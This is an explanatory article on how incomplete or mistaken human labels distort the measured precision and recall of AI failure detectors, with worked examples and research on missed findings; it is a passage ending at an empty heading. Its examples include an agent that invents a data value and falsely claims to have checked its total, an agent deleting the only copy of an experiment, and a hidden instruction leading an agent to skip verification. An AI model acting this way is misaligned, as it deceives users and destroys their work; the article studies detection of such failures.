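# Hand-made labels and the measured precision of AI failure detectors

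## What is a failure detector, and how is it scored against labels?

A failure detector is a program that reads the output of an AI system and identifies what went wrong in it. The detector is usually a language model itself, given written instructions and a list of problem types to look for. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line. For agents, the detector reads the trace, which is a step-by-step record of the agent's messages, tool calls and their results. Other detectors look for defects in code changes, including code that a model wrote. Others compare an answer with its source documents and mark the facts that the model invented.

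Developers use detectors to debug their agents, and evaluators have reason to use them too. The British AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* argues for reading traces because a pass rate shows how often an agent failed but not why. The institute analysed 6,390 traces of agents, built on nine models, that had attempted 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and anyone who saw only the pass rate would have mistaken those refusals for inability. Many of the traces were as long as a novel, so evaluators who want every trace read need a program to do much of the reading.

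Strands Agents' *Failure Detection* describes a current failure detector from a toolkit for building agents. The detector gives a language model the spans of a session (a span is one logged operation, such as a single model call or tool call) and a list of more than 20 categories of failure, from timeouts to fabricated tool results. For each problem, the model returns the span, the category, the evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each of these reports is called a flag. The user sets the minimum confidence for keeping a flag, which is 0.5 by default and 0.9 at the strictest setting. A higher minimum should mean fewer false alarms but more missed problems. To judge whether that trade is worthwhile, someone has to know what actually went wrong in the session.

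### One trace, from reading to score

In an invented example, an agent has to add up a town's rainfall for January to March from a data file and write a note of at most 100 words about it. Its trace has seven steps.

1. The agent lists the folder and finds two files, one for this year and one for last year.
2. It opens this year's file, which has 80 mm for January, 60 mm for February and a blank for March.
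3. It writes in its working notes that March had about 70 mm.
4. It adds the three figures and gets 210 mm.
5. It drafts the note, which runs to 140 words.
6. It saves the note.
7. It tells the user that it has checked the total against the weather service's records. It made no such check at any earlier step.

The label author, who makes the first set of labels, reads this from top to bottom and writes down two problems: the made-up March figure at step 3 and the overlong note at step 5. These two entries are the gold labels, which the benchmark treats as the truth. Step 7 looks like a routine sign-off, and the label author does not flag it.

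The detector then runs without access to the gold labels and returns three flags. Flag A, at step 4, is that the total includes a March figure absent from the file. Flag B, at step 7, is that the agent claims a check it never made. Flag C, at step 2, is that the agent opened last year's file, which is false.

Now somebody pairs flags with labels. Flag A describes the same problem as the first label, one step late; suppose the scorer lets that pass. It is then a true positive (TP), a flag that matches a gold label. Flags B and C match nothing, and each of these unmatched flags counts as a false positive (FP). The over-long note has a label and no flag, which makes it a false negative (FN). The usual measures follow from the three counts:

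precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 0.40

Precision is the share of flags that match a label, and recall is the share of labelled problems that the detector flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either of them is low. The tool garak has detectors that look for failures such as a successful jailbreak. Its documentation, *Detector Quality Metrics*, gives the same formulas and ranks detectors by F1. An F1 of 0.40 falls in its "poor" tier.

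Two detectors can have similar F1 scores but very different precision and recall. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had language models review code changes and compared their comments with 1,505 gold items. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an agent that fetched its own context, had a precision of 39.9% and a recall of 10.1%. Without the agent setup, the same model had a precision of 8.7% and a recall of 42.9%. The F1 scores were close, at 16.1% and 14.5%, although the agent made few comments and the benchmark counted more than 90% of the other setup's comments as wrong. An F1 score also needs a baseline for comparison. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that look for needless permissions in an agent's configuration. A dummy program that flagged every permission had perfect recall and an F1 of 0.601, compared with 0.695 for the language-model judge.

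### How near is near enough?

The scorer counted flag A as correct even though it was on a different step from the label. If the rule required the same step, flag A would match nothing either, and precision would fall from 0.33 to zero without any change in the detector. Every benchmark therefore has to define how close a flag must be to a label, in location and in meaning, and who or what decides whether they match.

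The simplest scoring rule compares identifiers. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, published 148 agent traces with 841 hand-labelled errors. Each label consists of a span ID, a category, the evidence, a description and an impact rating. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) explains that location accuracy on these traces is the share of predicted error spans whose ID matches that of a labelled span, which is effectively precision. Joint accuracy also requires the category to match. On the traces from open-ended research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model Deshpande and colleagues tested, had a location accuracy of 0.546 and a joint accuracy of 0.183. Some of the gap may come from the categories themselves. Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCompass*, had to translate their detector's categories into TRAIL's before scoring it, and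 they acknowledge that the translation can affect the result.

For answers with invented facts the unit is often the character. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, work with RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. If S is the set of characters inside the gold passages and D the set that the detector marked, then

precision = |D ∩ S| / |D| and recall = |D ∩ S| / |S|

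where the bars mean "number of characters in". A flag can now be partly right. If the label covers a 10-character date and the detector marks the 40-character clause around it, recall is 1, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.40, although most readers would say that the detector found the mistake. Dong and colleagues observe that with a passage of only a few words, a shift of one token (a word or part of a word) can take F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. Their own detector has an F1 of 84.8% when the question is whether an answer contains an invention anywhere, and 63.3% when it must mark the right characters.

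Code review benchmarks use both kinds of rule. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) lists some that count right and wrong flags on lines of code, and one that uses intersection over union, the overlap between flag and label divided by everything either covers. But review comments are prose, and two reviewers can describe the same bug in quite different words. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) warns that metrics based on shared words therefore underestimate valid comments. Recent studies instead ask a language model whether two comments mean the same thing, which adds a second fallible judge. To choose a metric, *From Static to Dynamic* compares candidates with human verdicts on a tenth of the generated comments. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review* (2025), people compared the comments.

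A detector's precision also depends on what counts as one problem. In one TRAIL trace, an agent repeatedly calls a page-scrolling tool with the wrong parameters. The gold labels list several formatting errors. The AgentCompass detector reported those and added a lack of self-correction, because the agent had ignored the error messages for ten steps in a row. Whether the extra flag lowers the detector's precision depends on whether it counts as a separate problem or a broader description of the same one. *MASIF* (2026) had four language models label the same 90 traces and found that they disagreed mostly about how fine-grained the labels should be and where one event ends, and less about obvious errors.

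### Three labelling tasks

The labels described so far have been lists of problems. In other benchmarks, labellers answer a different question, and different kinds of labels go wrong in different ways. People do most of the labelling. Of the eight benchmarks for diagnosing finished traces that Zhao and colleagues tabulate, seven use at least some human labels, and five of those use only human labels.

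**Did the run fail?** Each run has a single verdict, often from an automatic check of the final result, so scoring doesn't involve matching the location of a failure. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on this task using real agent runs. On software engineering, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 60.9% and a recall of 82.0%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 66.0% and a recall of 31.7%.

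The weak point of such a label is what the labeller gets to see. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026)

 started from 150 failed traces and kept the outcome hidden from its annotators. Some of the traces then appeared to contain no clear error, and the paper concedes that even human annotators may find a failed run acceptable when nothing in the trace gives the failure away. Nor does a pass mean a clean run. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find and finished its task. The run counts as solved, and the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

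**Which problems does it contain?** This is the task in TRAIL and in the rainfall example. The labeller writes an open-ended list, averaging 5.68 errors per trace in TRAIL, and nothing in a trace shows when the list is complete. Labellers can put an error in the wrong category or at the wrong span, but their typical mistake is to miss a problem. A detector that finds the missed problem is then scored as raising a false alarm.

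**Which step caused the failure?** *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake in a failed run a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step and later steps that followed correctly from it. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest counts. In the rainfall trace, that is step 3. The run would have succeeded if the agent had reported the gap in the data there and gone on correctly, whereas a shorter note at step 5 would still have contained a baseless total.

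When each run has one right answer, detectors are usually scored on accuracy, either at the exact step or within a few steps of it. The tolerance makes a large difference. In Rahman and colleagues' tests on software engineering, GPT-5.5 named the exact first mistake in 21.9% of failed runs and came within three steps of it in 48.7%. Labellers have difficulty choosing among several mistakes, and the three experts who labelled the failures for Zhang, Yin and colleagues were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own annotations. Some runs may have no single right step to label, since Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs.

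### The unlabelled counts as sound

The list of labelled problems must be complete as well as correct for precision to be measured accurately. In the rainfall example, flag B was right, since the agent claimed a check it had never made. But the label author missed this problem, so flag B was counted as a false positive along with flag C, which described no real problem. Measured precision, the share of flags that match a gold label, is therefore one in three, while true precision, the share that describe a real problem whether or not anyone labelled it, is two in three.

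The scoring thus assumes that anything without a label is sound, which is not always true. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports substantial omissions in RAGTruth's original labels, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues report much the same of benchmarks that take their gold items from reviewers' comments on a code change. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Analyze Multiple Dimensions of Code Review* avoids the assumption by counting both the comments that match the gold answer and the comments that identify a genuine problem, whether or not they match. Most scoring uses only the first count. Confidence intervals don't account for label errors either. garak, for example, computes its intervals by resampling the labelled examples 10,000 times, which carries any errors in the labels into the resamples.

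## How far can missing labels lower measured precision?

Let p be measured precision and g the share of unmatched flags that describe a real problem. A fraction p of the flags matches a label and a fraction 1 − p does not, and g of those unmatched flags should have counted as correct. So

true precision = p + g(1 − p)

For the rainfall example this gives 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. In terms of errors, the formula is 1 − true precision = (1 − g)(1 − p). *Language Independent Acquisition of Abbreviations* (2017) uses this version for programs that pair abbreviations with their full forms. The list of known pairs was incomplete, so people judged a random sample of 200 pairs that were not on the list. Multiplying the measured error rate by the share they found to be wrong gave the corrected error rate.

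A random sample of unmatched flags is enough to estimate g, because g is a proportion. If someone reads n of these flags, the standard error of the corrected precision is about (1 − p)√(g(1 − g)/n). For example, if p is 60% and 40 of 100 sampled flags are real problems, the corrected precision is 76%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Some kinds of flag may be right more often than others, and *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) estimates the proportion separately for two groups of apparent false positives.

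The shortfall is g(1 − p), so it can be large only when measured precision is low. A detector measured at 90% can have a true precision at most 10 points higher, but one measured at 10% could have a true precision anywhere from 10% to 100%. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a case close to that extreme. It collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 code repositories fixed over 18 months, and had coding agents look for bugs in the code as it stood at the start of that period. No agent's measured precision exceeded 8.1%, although a panel of language models judged 84% of the unmatched findings to be real bugs. With p at about 7% and g at 84%, the formula gives a true precision of 0.07 + 0.84 × 0.93 = 0.85, in line with the 85% of all findings that the evaluators judged valid.

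Missing labels also limit the measured precision of a perfect detector, one that flags every real problem and nothing else. Its measured precision equals the share of real problems that have labels. Paina and colleagues estimated that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within five to ten years. A program that found exactly those bugs would have a measured precision of 26% to 47%.

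### Eighty labels and sixty flags

Suppose a set of traces has 80 labelled problems and a detector returns 60 flags, 36 of which each match a different label. Measured precision is 36/60, or 60%, and recall is 36/80, or 45%. Someone then rereads the 24 unmatched flags and finds that 10 describe real problems the label author missed. Now g is 10/24 and precision is 46/60, or 77%. Adding the 10 problems to the 80 labelled ones raises recall to 46/90, or 51%.

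If the traces also contain 30 problems that both the label author and the detector missed, precision stays at 77% because no flag refers to them, but recall falls to 46/120, or 38%.

| Problems counted | Number of problems | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 80 | 36 | 60% | 45% |
| After re-reading the unmatched flags | 90 | 46 | 77% | 51% |
| All real problems | 120 | 46 | 77% | 38% |

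The re-reading improved the estimate of precision but made the estimate of recall worse. Searching for missing labels only among the detector's flags adds only problems that the detector found. Each one adds 1 to both the top and the bottom of the recall fraction, which raises any fraction below 1. Unlabelled problems that the detector missed would add only to the bottom, but nobody has looked for them. In this example, 13 of them would be enough to bring true recall below the original 45%. Estimating how many there are requires other methods, such as comparing what independent labellers find.

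The original 45% would have been a fair estimate if the 80 labelled problems were a random draw from all 120. They weren't, since the detector found 45% of the labelled problems but only 10 of the 40 unlabelled ones. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, work out what follows if the draw is random. Their setting is one in which some positive examples have labels and everything else is an unlabelled mixture. Applied to the unlabelled items alone, their formula for precision becomes

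g = αγ / η

where α is the share of unlabelled items that contain a real problem, γ is recall, and η is the share of unlabelled items that the detector flags. This gives g without anyone re-reading a flag, provided that α is known.

Suppose the traces have 1,000 unlabelled steps, 40 of which contain one real problem each, and the 24 unmatched flags fall on 24 different steps. Then α is 0.04, γ is 0.45 and η is 0.024, so g should be 0.75. That would mean 18 of the unmatched flags mark real problems and the true precision is 90%, but re-reading the flags turned up only 10 real problems. The formula's estimate is too high because it assumes that the detector finds unlabelled problems as often as labelled ones. If the problems that people overlook are also harder for detectors to find, this error is expected, and reading the flags is safer than relying on the formula.

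### When two detectors change places

A benchmark with missing labels could still rank detectors correctly. Suppose the same share g of each detector's apparent false positives are real failures that the labels missed. A detector with measured precision p then has true precision g + (1 − g)p, which rises with p, so the order doesn't change. The true gaps between detectors are smaller than the measured ones. If g is 0.5, a measured lead of 10 points is a true lead of 5. The order can change only if g differs between detectors.

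Suppose two other detectors run on the same traces. Detector X mostly flags the kinds of problems the label author had in mind, such as formatting errors. Detector Y often flags unusual problems, such as the false claim at the end of the rainfall trace.

| Detector | Flags | Matched | Measured precision | Unmatched but real | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 30 | 60% | 2 | 64% |
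| Y | 50 | 25 | 50% | 15 | 80% |

The missing labels lower Y's measured precision by 30 points and X's by 4. Y would have the higher true precision even if only 8 of its 25 unmatched flags were real. The ranking on recall also reverses. X leads by 38% to 31% against the 80 labels, but if all the real flags describe different problems, Y leads by 33% to 27% against all 120 problems.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from search engine evaluation, where people can't judge every document for every query. They usually judge the documents that some existing systems return and treat the rest as irrelevant. *BEIR* (2021) examined the effect on a collection of questions about Covid-19. It measured nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. BM25, which matches words, scored 0.656, and the neural system ANCE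 scored 0.654. But nobody had judged 14.4% of ANCE's top ten results, compared with 6.4% of BM25's. People then judged the missing documents for all the systems tested, without knowing which system had returned each one. ANCE's score rose to 0.735, and BM25's rose only to 0.668.

Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, did this on a larger scale and found 29,824 relevant passages without labels, compared with 6,976 that had them. After they added the new labels, 20 of 25 search systems changed rank. Most of those labels came from two language-model agents that argued opposite sides until they agreed, so they contain some errors. Ban and colleagues conclude that missing labels hurt the systems with many unlabelled hits most, but two of the systems don't fit that pattern. Newly found relevant passages made up 20.8% of the top ten results for the neural system Arctic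 and 14.6% for BM25, yet the success rate, which is the share of queries with at least one relevant passage in the top ten, rose by only 0.11 for Arctic and by 0.23 for BM25. New labels could do little to raise the rate of a system that already succeeded on most queries.

A single label per query can distort a ranking even more. In the MS MARCO collection, 94% of the development queries have only one known relevant passage. For *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021), Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues had crowd workers compare the top results of leading systems with the official answers for 500 queries. The passages the workers preferred became the new labels. A system that always put the official answer first would score a perfect 1 on the old labels and 0.332 on the new ones. The system that ranked third on the old labels scored 0.583 on the new ones and moved to first place. The workers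 chose the best passage rather than every relevant one, so the study is only partial evidence about missing labels.

Adding missing labels doesn't always change which system scores highest. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) added missing labels to a collection of arguments to test whether their absence explained the poor scores of neural systems, and BM25 still scored higher.

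*Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of the Covid-19 collection, reports that comparisons are mostly stable if the systems have similar numbers of unjudged documents. If the numbers are uneven, it recommends requiring a larger difference in scores before declaring a winner. This rule is hard to apply to failure detectors because search evaluators record which documents they judged irrelevant, whereas a label author normally records only problems. The labels therefore don't show whether an unmatched flag points to a step that the label author considered and cleared or to one that they barely read. Someone has to read a sample of each detector's unmatched flags to learn whether g differs between detectors.

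### False labels and lost matches

All this assumes that a flag which matches a label is correct. If only a share v of the matched flags describe real problems, the formula becomes

true precision = vp + g(1 − p)

Measured precision is a guaranteed lower bound on true precision only if v is 1. In the 80-label example, suppose that 6 of the 36 matches are unsound. The remaining 30 matches and the 10 real problems among the unmatched flags make 40 correct flags out of 60, a true precision of 67%. If none of the unmatched flags were real problems, true precision would be 50%, below the measured 60%. The measured figure is too high whenever the unsound matches outnumber the real problems among the unmatched flags.

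Some labels describe no real problem. Paina and colleagues had a language model check all 2,457 of their reference bugs, and it rejected 8.5%. They also checked 100 of the bugs by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, and rejected 12. The model had rejected 17 of those 100, but only 6 bugs were on both lists. Because the two checks agreed so poorly, they kept the whole set. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), which studied boxes drawn around pedestrians in street scenes, found 85 false labels in one dataset. It notes that false labels are easier to find than missing ones, because each only needs a check. Checking whether a reported bug is real seems much harder than checking a pedestrian box.

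Tests can create doubtful labels too. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, called a program defective if it failed a hidden test suite, and had language models audit the code without seeing those tests. Three families of auditors read the code repeatedly and still didn't flag 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two model raters judged that for 44 of the 57, the written specification didn't settle what the program should do. The rating came after the results were in, and one rater was the agent that had run the experiments, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, failing to flag a program with such an unclear specification is weak evidence against a detector.

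False labels on items the detector doesn't flag have no effect on precision, but they lower measured recall. In the 80-label example, if 8 of the 44 labels without a flag aren't real problems, recall is 36/72, or 50%, instead of 45%. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of solar-panel registries, made this correction with real data. Annotators re-examined 250 registered systems that a detection program had missed in aerial images and found no visible rooftop system for 17 of them. Removing such entries raised measured recall. Jain and colleagues show that when some positive labels are false, a correction requires both the proportion of false labels and the proportion of real problems among the unlabelled items.

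Strict location rules cause a different error, in which the scorer fails to match a correct flag to its correct label. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) accepts a flag only if it is within one line of the label. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) allows five lines and combines distance with shared words and the type of error. A correct flag three lines from its label fails the iCodeReviewer rule but could pass the Cross-Context Review rule. When a match is missed, the scorer counts the flag as a false positive and the label as a false negative.

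The precision correction covers both missing labels and lost matches, since g counts any unmatched flag that is right. Recall also depends on whether the flagged problems are already on the list. If 4 of the 10 real unmatched flags in the example describe listed problems, the list grows to 86 problems instead of 90, and recall is 46/86, or 53%. The person who re-reads the flags should therefore record whether each real problem is new. Duplicate flags matter for the same reason. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) credits each planted error at most once per review, so a second correct flag on the same error would seem to lower precision. Two flags on one new problem may both be correct, but they count as only one problem in recall.

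Loosening the rule can lower v, because a flag may then match a nearby label for a different fault. Paina and colleagues avoided most of this problem by prompting a language model to check whether fixing one bug would also fix the other. On findings with 67 expert-confirmed matches, the matcher averaged 98.8% precision and 97.6% recall, so poor matching can't explain much of the agents' low scores.

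### Publishing recall alone

Some researchers respond to incomplete labels by not reporting precision. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reviewing agent finds more problems in code if it can also read the trace of the agent that wrote it. A language model compared 339 pieces of agent-written code with reference solutions and produced 882 reference comments. Reviewers that saw only the code change recovered 23.0% of these comments on average, and those that turned the trace into a list of questions with links to the evidence recovered 30.4%. Luo and colleagues don't report precision because a comment outside the reference set may still be valid, so counting it as a false positive would be misleading. They acknowledge that their results therefore measure coverage of the reference comments, not the correctness or noise of the reviews.

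Their objection to the usual precision figure is sound, especially for reference comments built from the differences between two solutions. But recall alone favors detectors that report more findings. Among the agents that Paina and colleagues tested, recall and the number of findings had a correlation of 0.94. In the code review tests of *OpenCodeReview* (2026), some versions of Claude Code had a recall of 23% to 29% and a precision of 7% to 8%, while the OpenCodeReview system had a recall of 12% to 20% and a precision of 25% to 38%. A ranking by recall alone would place those versions of Claude Code above OpenCodeReview without showing developers how many more unmatched comments they produce.

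The same tradeoff appears when tests, rather than missing labels, determine which items count as sound. When Dong gave an auditor of scientific code the whole research problem as the task, it flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. When the task named only the step that the code had to perform, it flagged 72.8% and 36.0%. Judged by recall alone, the narrower task is worse. Dong argues that a recall figure doesn't carry over to other settings without its false-positive rate, though he also found real defects in some items from his other studies that he had believed clean.

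Recall also treats every miss alike. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. A human reviewer pointed out that one file referred to a folder that didn't exist, while an AI reviewer praised the file's folder structure. This counts as the same miss as not mentioning the folder, although the praise could mislead a developer.

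Luo and colleagues report the number of comments, which allows a rough check on whether gains come from making more of them. When GitHub's Copilot tool reviewed code written by GPT-5.6 Sol, adding the coding agent's messages raised the number of reference comments recovered from 31 to 40, while total comments fell from 251 to 217, so the gain can't come from making more comments. Another method had the reviewer read the code first, then use the trace to challenge its own assessment. With Copilot, this produced 11% to 23% more comments than reviewing the code alone and recovered 13% to 25% more reference comments, so the extra comments could account for most of the gain.

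Leaving out precision doesn't remove the effect of missing labels either, because recall uses the same incomplete list. Detectors X and Y swapped ranks on recall as well as on precision. Luo and colleagues use the careful term "reference recall", but a reader who takes it to mean recall over all problems makes the same mistake they left out precision to prevent.

It is better to publish measured precision together with the results of reading a sample of unmatched flags. This takes a modest amount of work. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) had experts directly judge 150 comments from 11 review tools, which gives an estimate of true precision without a gold list. Measured precision can be informative even when uncorrected. In the tests by Paina and colleagues, three of the four models with the lowest measured precision also had the lowest share of valid findings, at 64% to 73%, compared with 89% to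 95% for the others.

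## Why do careful labellers miss real problems?

The label author in the rainfall example read all seven steps and still missed the agent's false claim to have checked its total. Even trained people who are trying hard miss problems, though carelessness could explain a single miss like this one. They also miss some kinds of problem more than others, so missing labels can lower one detector's measured precision more than another's. Most of the evidence comes from fields that have studied missed findings for longer, such as radiology, baggage screening and usability testing.

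### Stopping after the first explanation

Someone who labels a failed run usually wants to know why it failed. In the rainfall trace, the made-up March figure explains the baseless total, so once the labeller has written it down, they have less left to explain in the later steps. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for a similar effect, in which finding one abnormality in an image makes a reader more likely to miss another. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 years of research on the effect and reports that it can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

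The name comes from the original explanation, that the reader feels satisfied and stops looking. Early tests gave this little support. Radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, although the second abnormality still made them miss more. Adamo and colleagues therefore also consider whether finding a target primes people to look for similar ones. In a simulated baggage search with close to 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, but still missed some that were identical to it. Attention and memory also seem to play a part, because people missed fewer second targets when the experimenters removed the first from the display once it was found.

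Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the original explanation new support in *Satisfaction of search*. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, some easy to spot and some hard, and asked 60 people without medical training to find every face. A smaller group of radiologists did the same task. Each test scene had three versions, which differed only in whether they contained the easy face, the hard face or both. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per image. Both groups found the hard face less often when the easy one was also present, and the effect was largest for participants who stopped searching soonest after finding the first face.

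That correlation could exist only because careless people both stop early and miss more. However, an earlier experiment described by Adamo and colleagues found the same link after accounting for how well each person sustained attention. The size of the effect is less certain. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) show in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* that the common way of calculating second-target misses is biased and can produce an effect where none exists. When they corrected for this bias in two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer significant.

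All these explanations could plausibly apply to traces, although the experiments used pictures. Even a labeller who reads a whole trace may find two formatting errors, start looking for more of them, and miss a false claim.

### Rare problems

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for a tool in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. A tool was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of the displays. Each person searched 200 displays at each of the two higher rates and 2,000 at the lowest, so that 20 contained a tool. After each answer, the experimenters told people whether they were right. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and more than four times that share when only 1% did.

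When tools were rare, people also answered "absent" faster than they answered "present", which suggests that they gave up too soon. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe suggest that people may also miss targets because they change how much evidence they need before reporting one, or because they give the wrong response by accident. A labeller who writes a description of each problem is unlikely to give the wrong response by accident, but could easily give up early or dismiss a doubtful case.

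The effect also occurs in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

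The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to fix. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt that tried seven changes to the task, including having two people search together. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. But rare targets don't always cause more misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. The size of the effect in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues may also not carry over to labellers, who, unlike the people in that experiment, rarely learn what they missed.

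Problems as a whole aren't rare in failure benchmarks (TRAIL's traces contain several labelled errors on average), but particular kinds can be. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A labeller with a list of 20 failure categories may likewise stop expecting the ones that rarely come up.

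Labellers also have to compare the steps of a trace with each other. The rainfall agent's claim to have checked its total looks like any other sentence, and a reader has to compare it with the earlier steps to see that it is false. Visual search experiments show that people overlook things they would recognise if they attended to them. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, count unnoticed typos among such errors, so the finding extends to text. But these experiments can't show how often people fail to compare one step with another.

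### Different people, different lists

Usability evaluators do a job closer to open-ended labelling. They inspect a product, or watch people use it, and write down the problems they notice. Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies of this work in *The evaluator effect* (2003, first published in 2001). The studies covered three common methods, and in each study several evaluators applied the same method to the same system. Agreement between two evaluators is the number of problems both found divided by the number either found. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. Disagreement occurred among experienced evaluators as well as novices, and over severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

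To see what this could do to a detector's score, suppose one evaluator's list serves as the gold labels and another's as the flags. Both lists contain n problems, all of them real, and m problems appear on both. If J is the agreement, then J = m / (2n − m), and the second evaluator's measured precision is

m / n = 2J / (1 + J)

An agreement of 5% gives a measured precision of 10%, and an agreement of 65% gives 79%. The second evaluator gets these scores despite making no false reports.

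Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 different problems, of which 20% were on all four evaluators' lists and 46% were on only one. These figures imply that the average evaluator found about half of the 93, so a detector that found exactly those 93 would have a measured precision of about 50% against one evaluator's list. The evaluators agreed more about severe problems, but only 41% of those were on all four lists.

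Some of this disagreement may not be due to missed problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen blame vague criteria that let evaluators accept anything as a problem, so an item on only one list may not be a real problem. They also blame vague procedures, which lead evaluators to anchor on certain observations, and vague goals, which lead them to test different tasks. Loose or inconsistent matching of problem descriptions could also make agreement look lower or higher than it was. According to MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, only one of the studies it compared defined when two descriptions referred to the same problem.

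Evaluators may not notice how much their lists of problems differ. In *Usability Inspections by Groups of Specialists*, 11 specialists inspected a website separately and then met in groups to combine their findings. Any two specialists' findings overlapped by only 9% on average, but the specialists felt that they largely agreed. A labeller's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a list is complete.

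### Too little time or knowledge

Reading a 90,000-word trace once at 250 words a minute takes six hours, without going back to compare steps. A labeller with hundreds of such traces will probably skim. Radiologists also leave areas unsearched. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24% to 36% of missed targets in mammography were in such areas. Radiologists inspected only about half of an image before deciding that nothing was there.

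The study found that people searched more accurately when they saw an image one segment at a time. Showing labellers one step at a time might similarly reduce skipping, but it could make contradictions between distant steps harder to spot.

A labeller can also read every word and not recognise a mistake. Suppose an agent analyses a drug trial and treats ten measurements from one patient as if they came from ten patients. The code runs and the result looks tidy, so a labeller who doesn't know statistics has no reason to object. An expert would be more likely to see the mistake, but expertise doesn't prevent the other kinds of miss. Radiologists overlooked second targets in the forest photographs and rare cancers in the clinic, and experienced usability evaluators produced different lists.

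### Unclear definitions

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic agent traces, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe trace has one label for the source of the risk, one for the failure mode (what the agent did wrong) and one for the resulting harm. To test the labels, three graduate students with a background in agent safety independently labelled 50 unsafe traces, using the full definitions and rules. Their choices matched the final labels 84.7% of the time each for risk source and for harm, but only 67.3% of the time for failure mode, where individual students ranged from 60% to 72%.

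Li and colleagues attribute the lower figure to failure modes with similar meanings. In one of their traces, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip verification and post an unverified summary to Discord, a chat platform. Under ATBench's taxonomy, this could be an unconfirmed action, a failure to check a tool's output or the spread of unverified information, so two people who agree on what happened could still choose different labels.

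If the scorer requires the category to match, a detector can lose credit for choosing a different but reasonable category. A definition can also leave unclear whether something is a problem at all. ATBench counts wasteful execution as a failure even when the agent completes the task correctly, but a labeller with a narrower idea of failure wouldn't record it.

ATBench also leaves some problems out on purpose. Its annotators choose the failure mode most central to the main chain of events "rather than tagging every incidental issue". This suits ATBench because its detectors also have to choose one. But if someone used the same labels to score a detector that lists every problem, each real secondary problem it reported would count as a false alarm. Merge rules that drop disputed problems can have the same effect.

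Broad questions seem much easier to label than detailed ones. Five reviewers checked every ATBench trace before release. They changed the safe or unsafe verdict on only 5 of the 1,000 traces but corrected 165 detailed labels, spread over about a quarter of the unsafe traces. Still, unclear categories can't explain most of the detectors' errors, because the best model matched the failure mode in 16.5% of unsafe traces, while the students matched it in 67.3%.

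### Facts the text doesn't show

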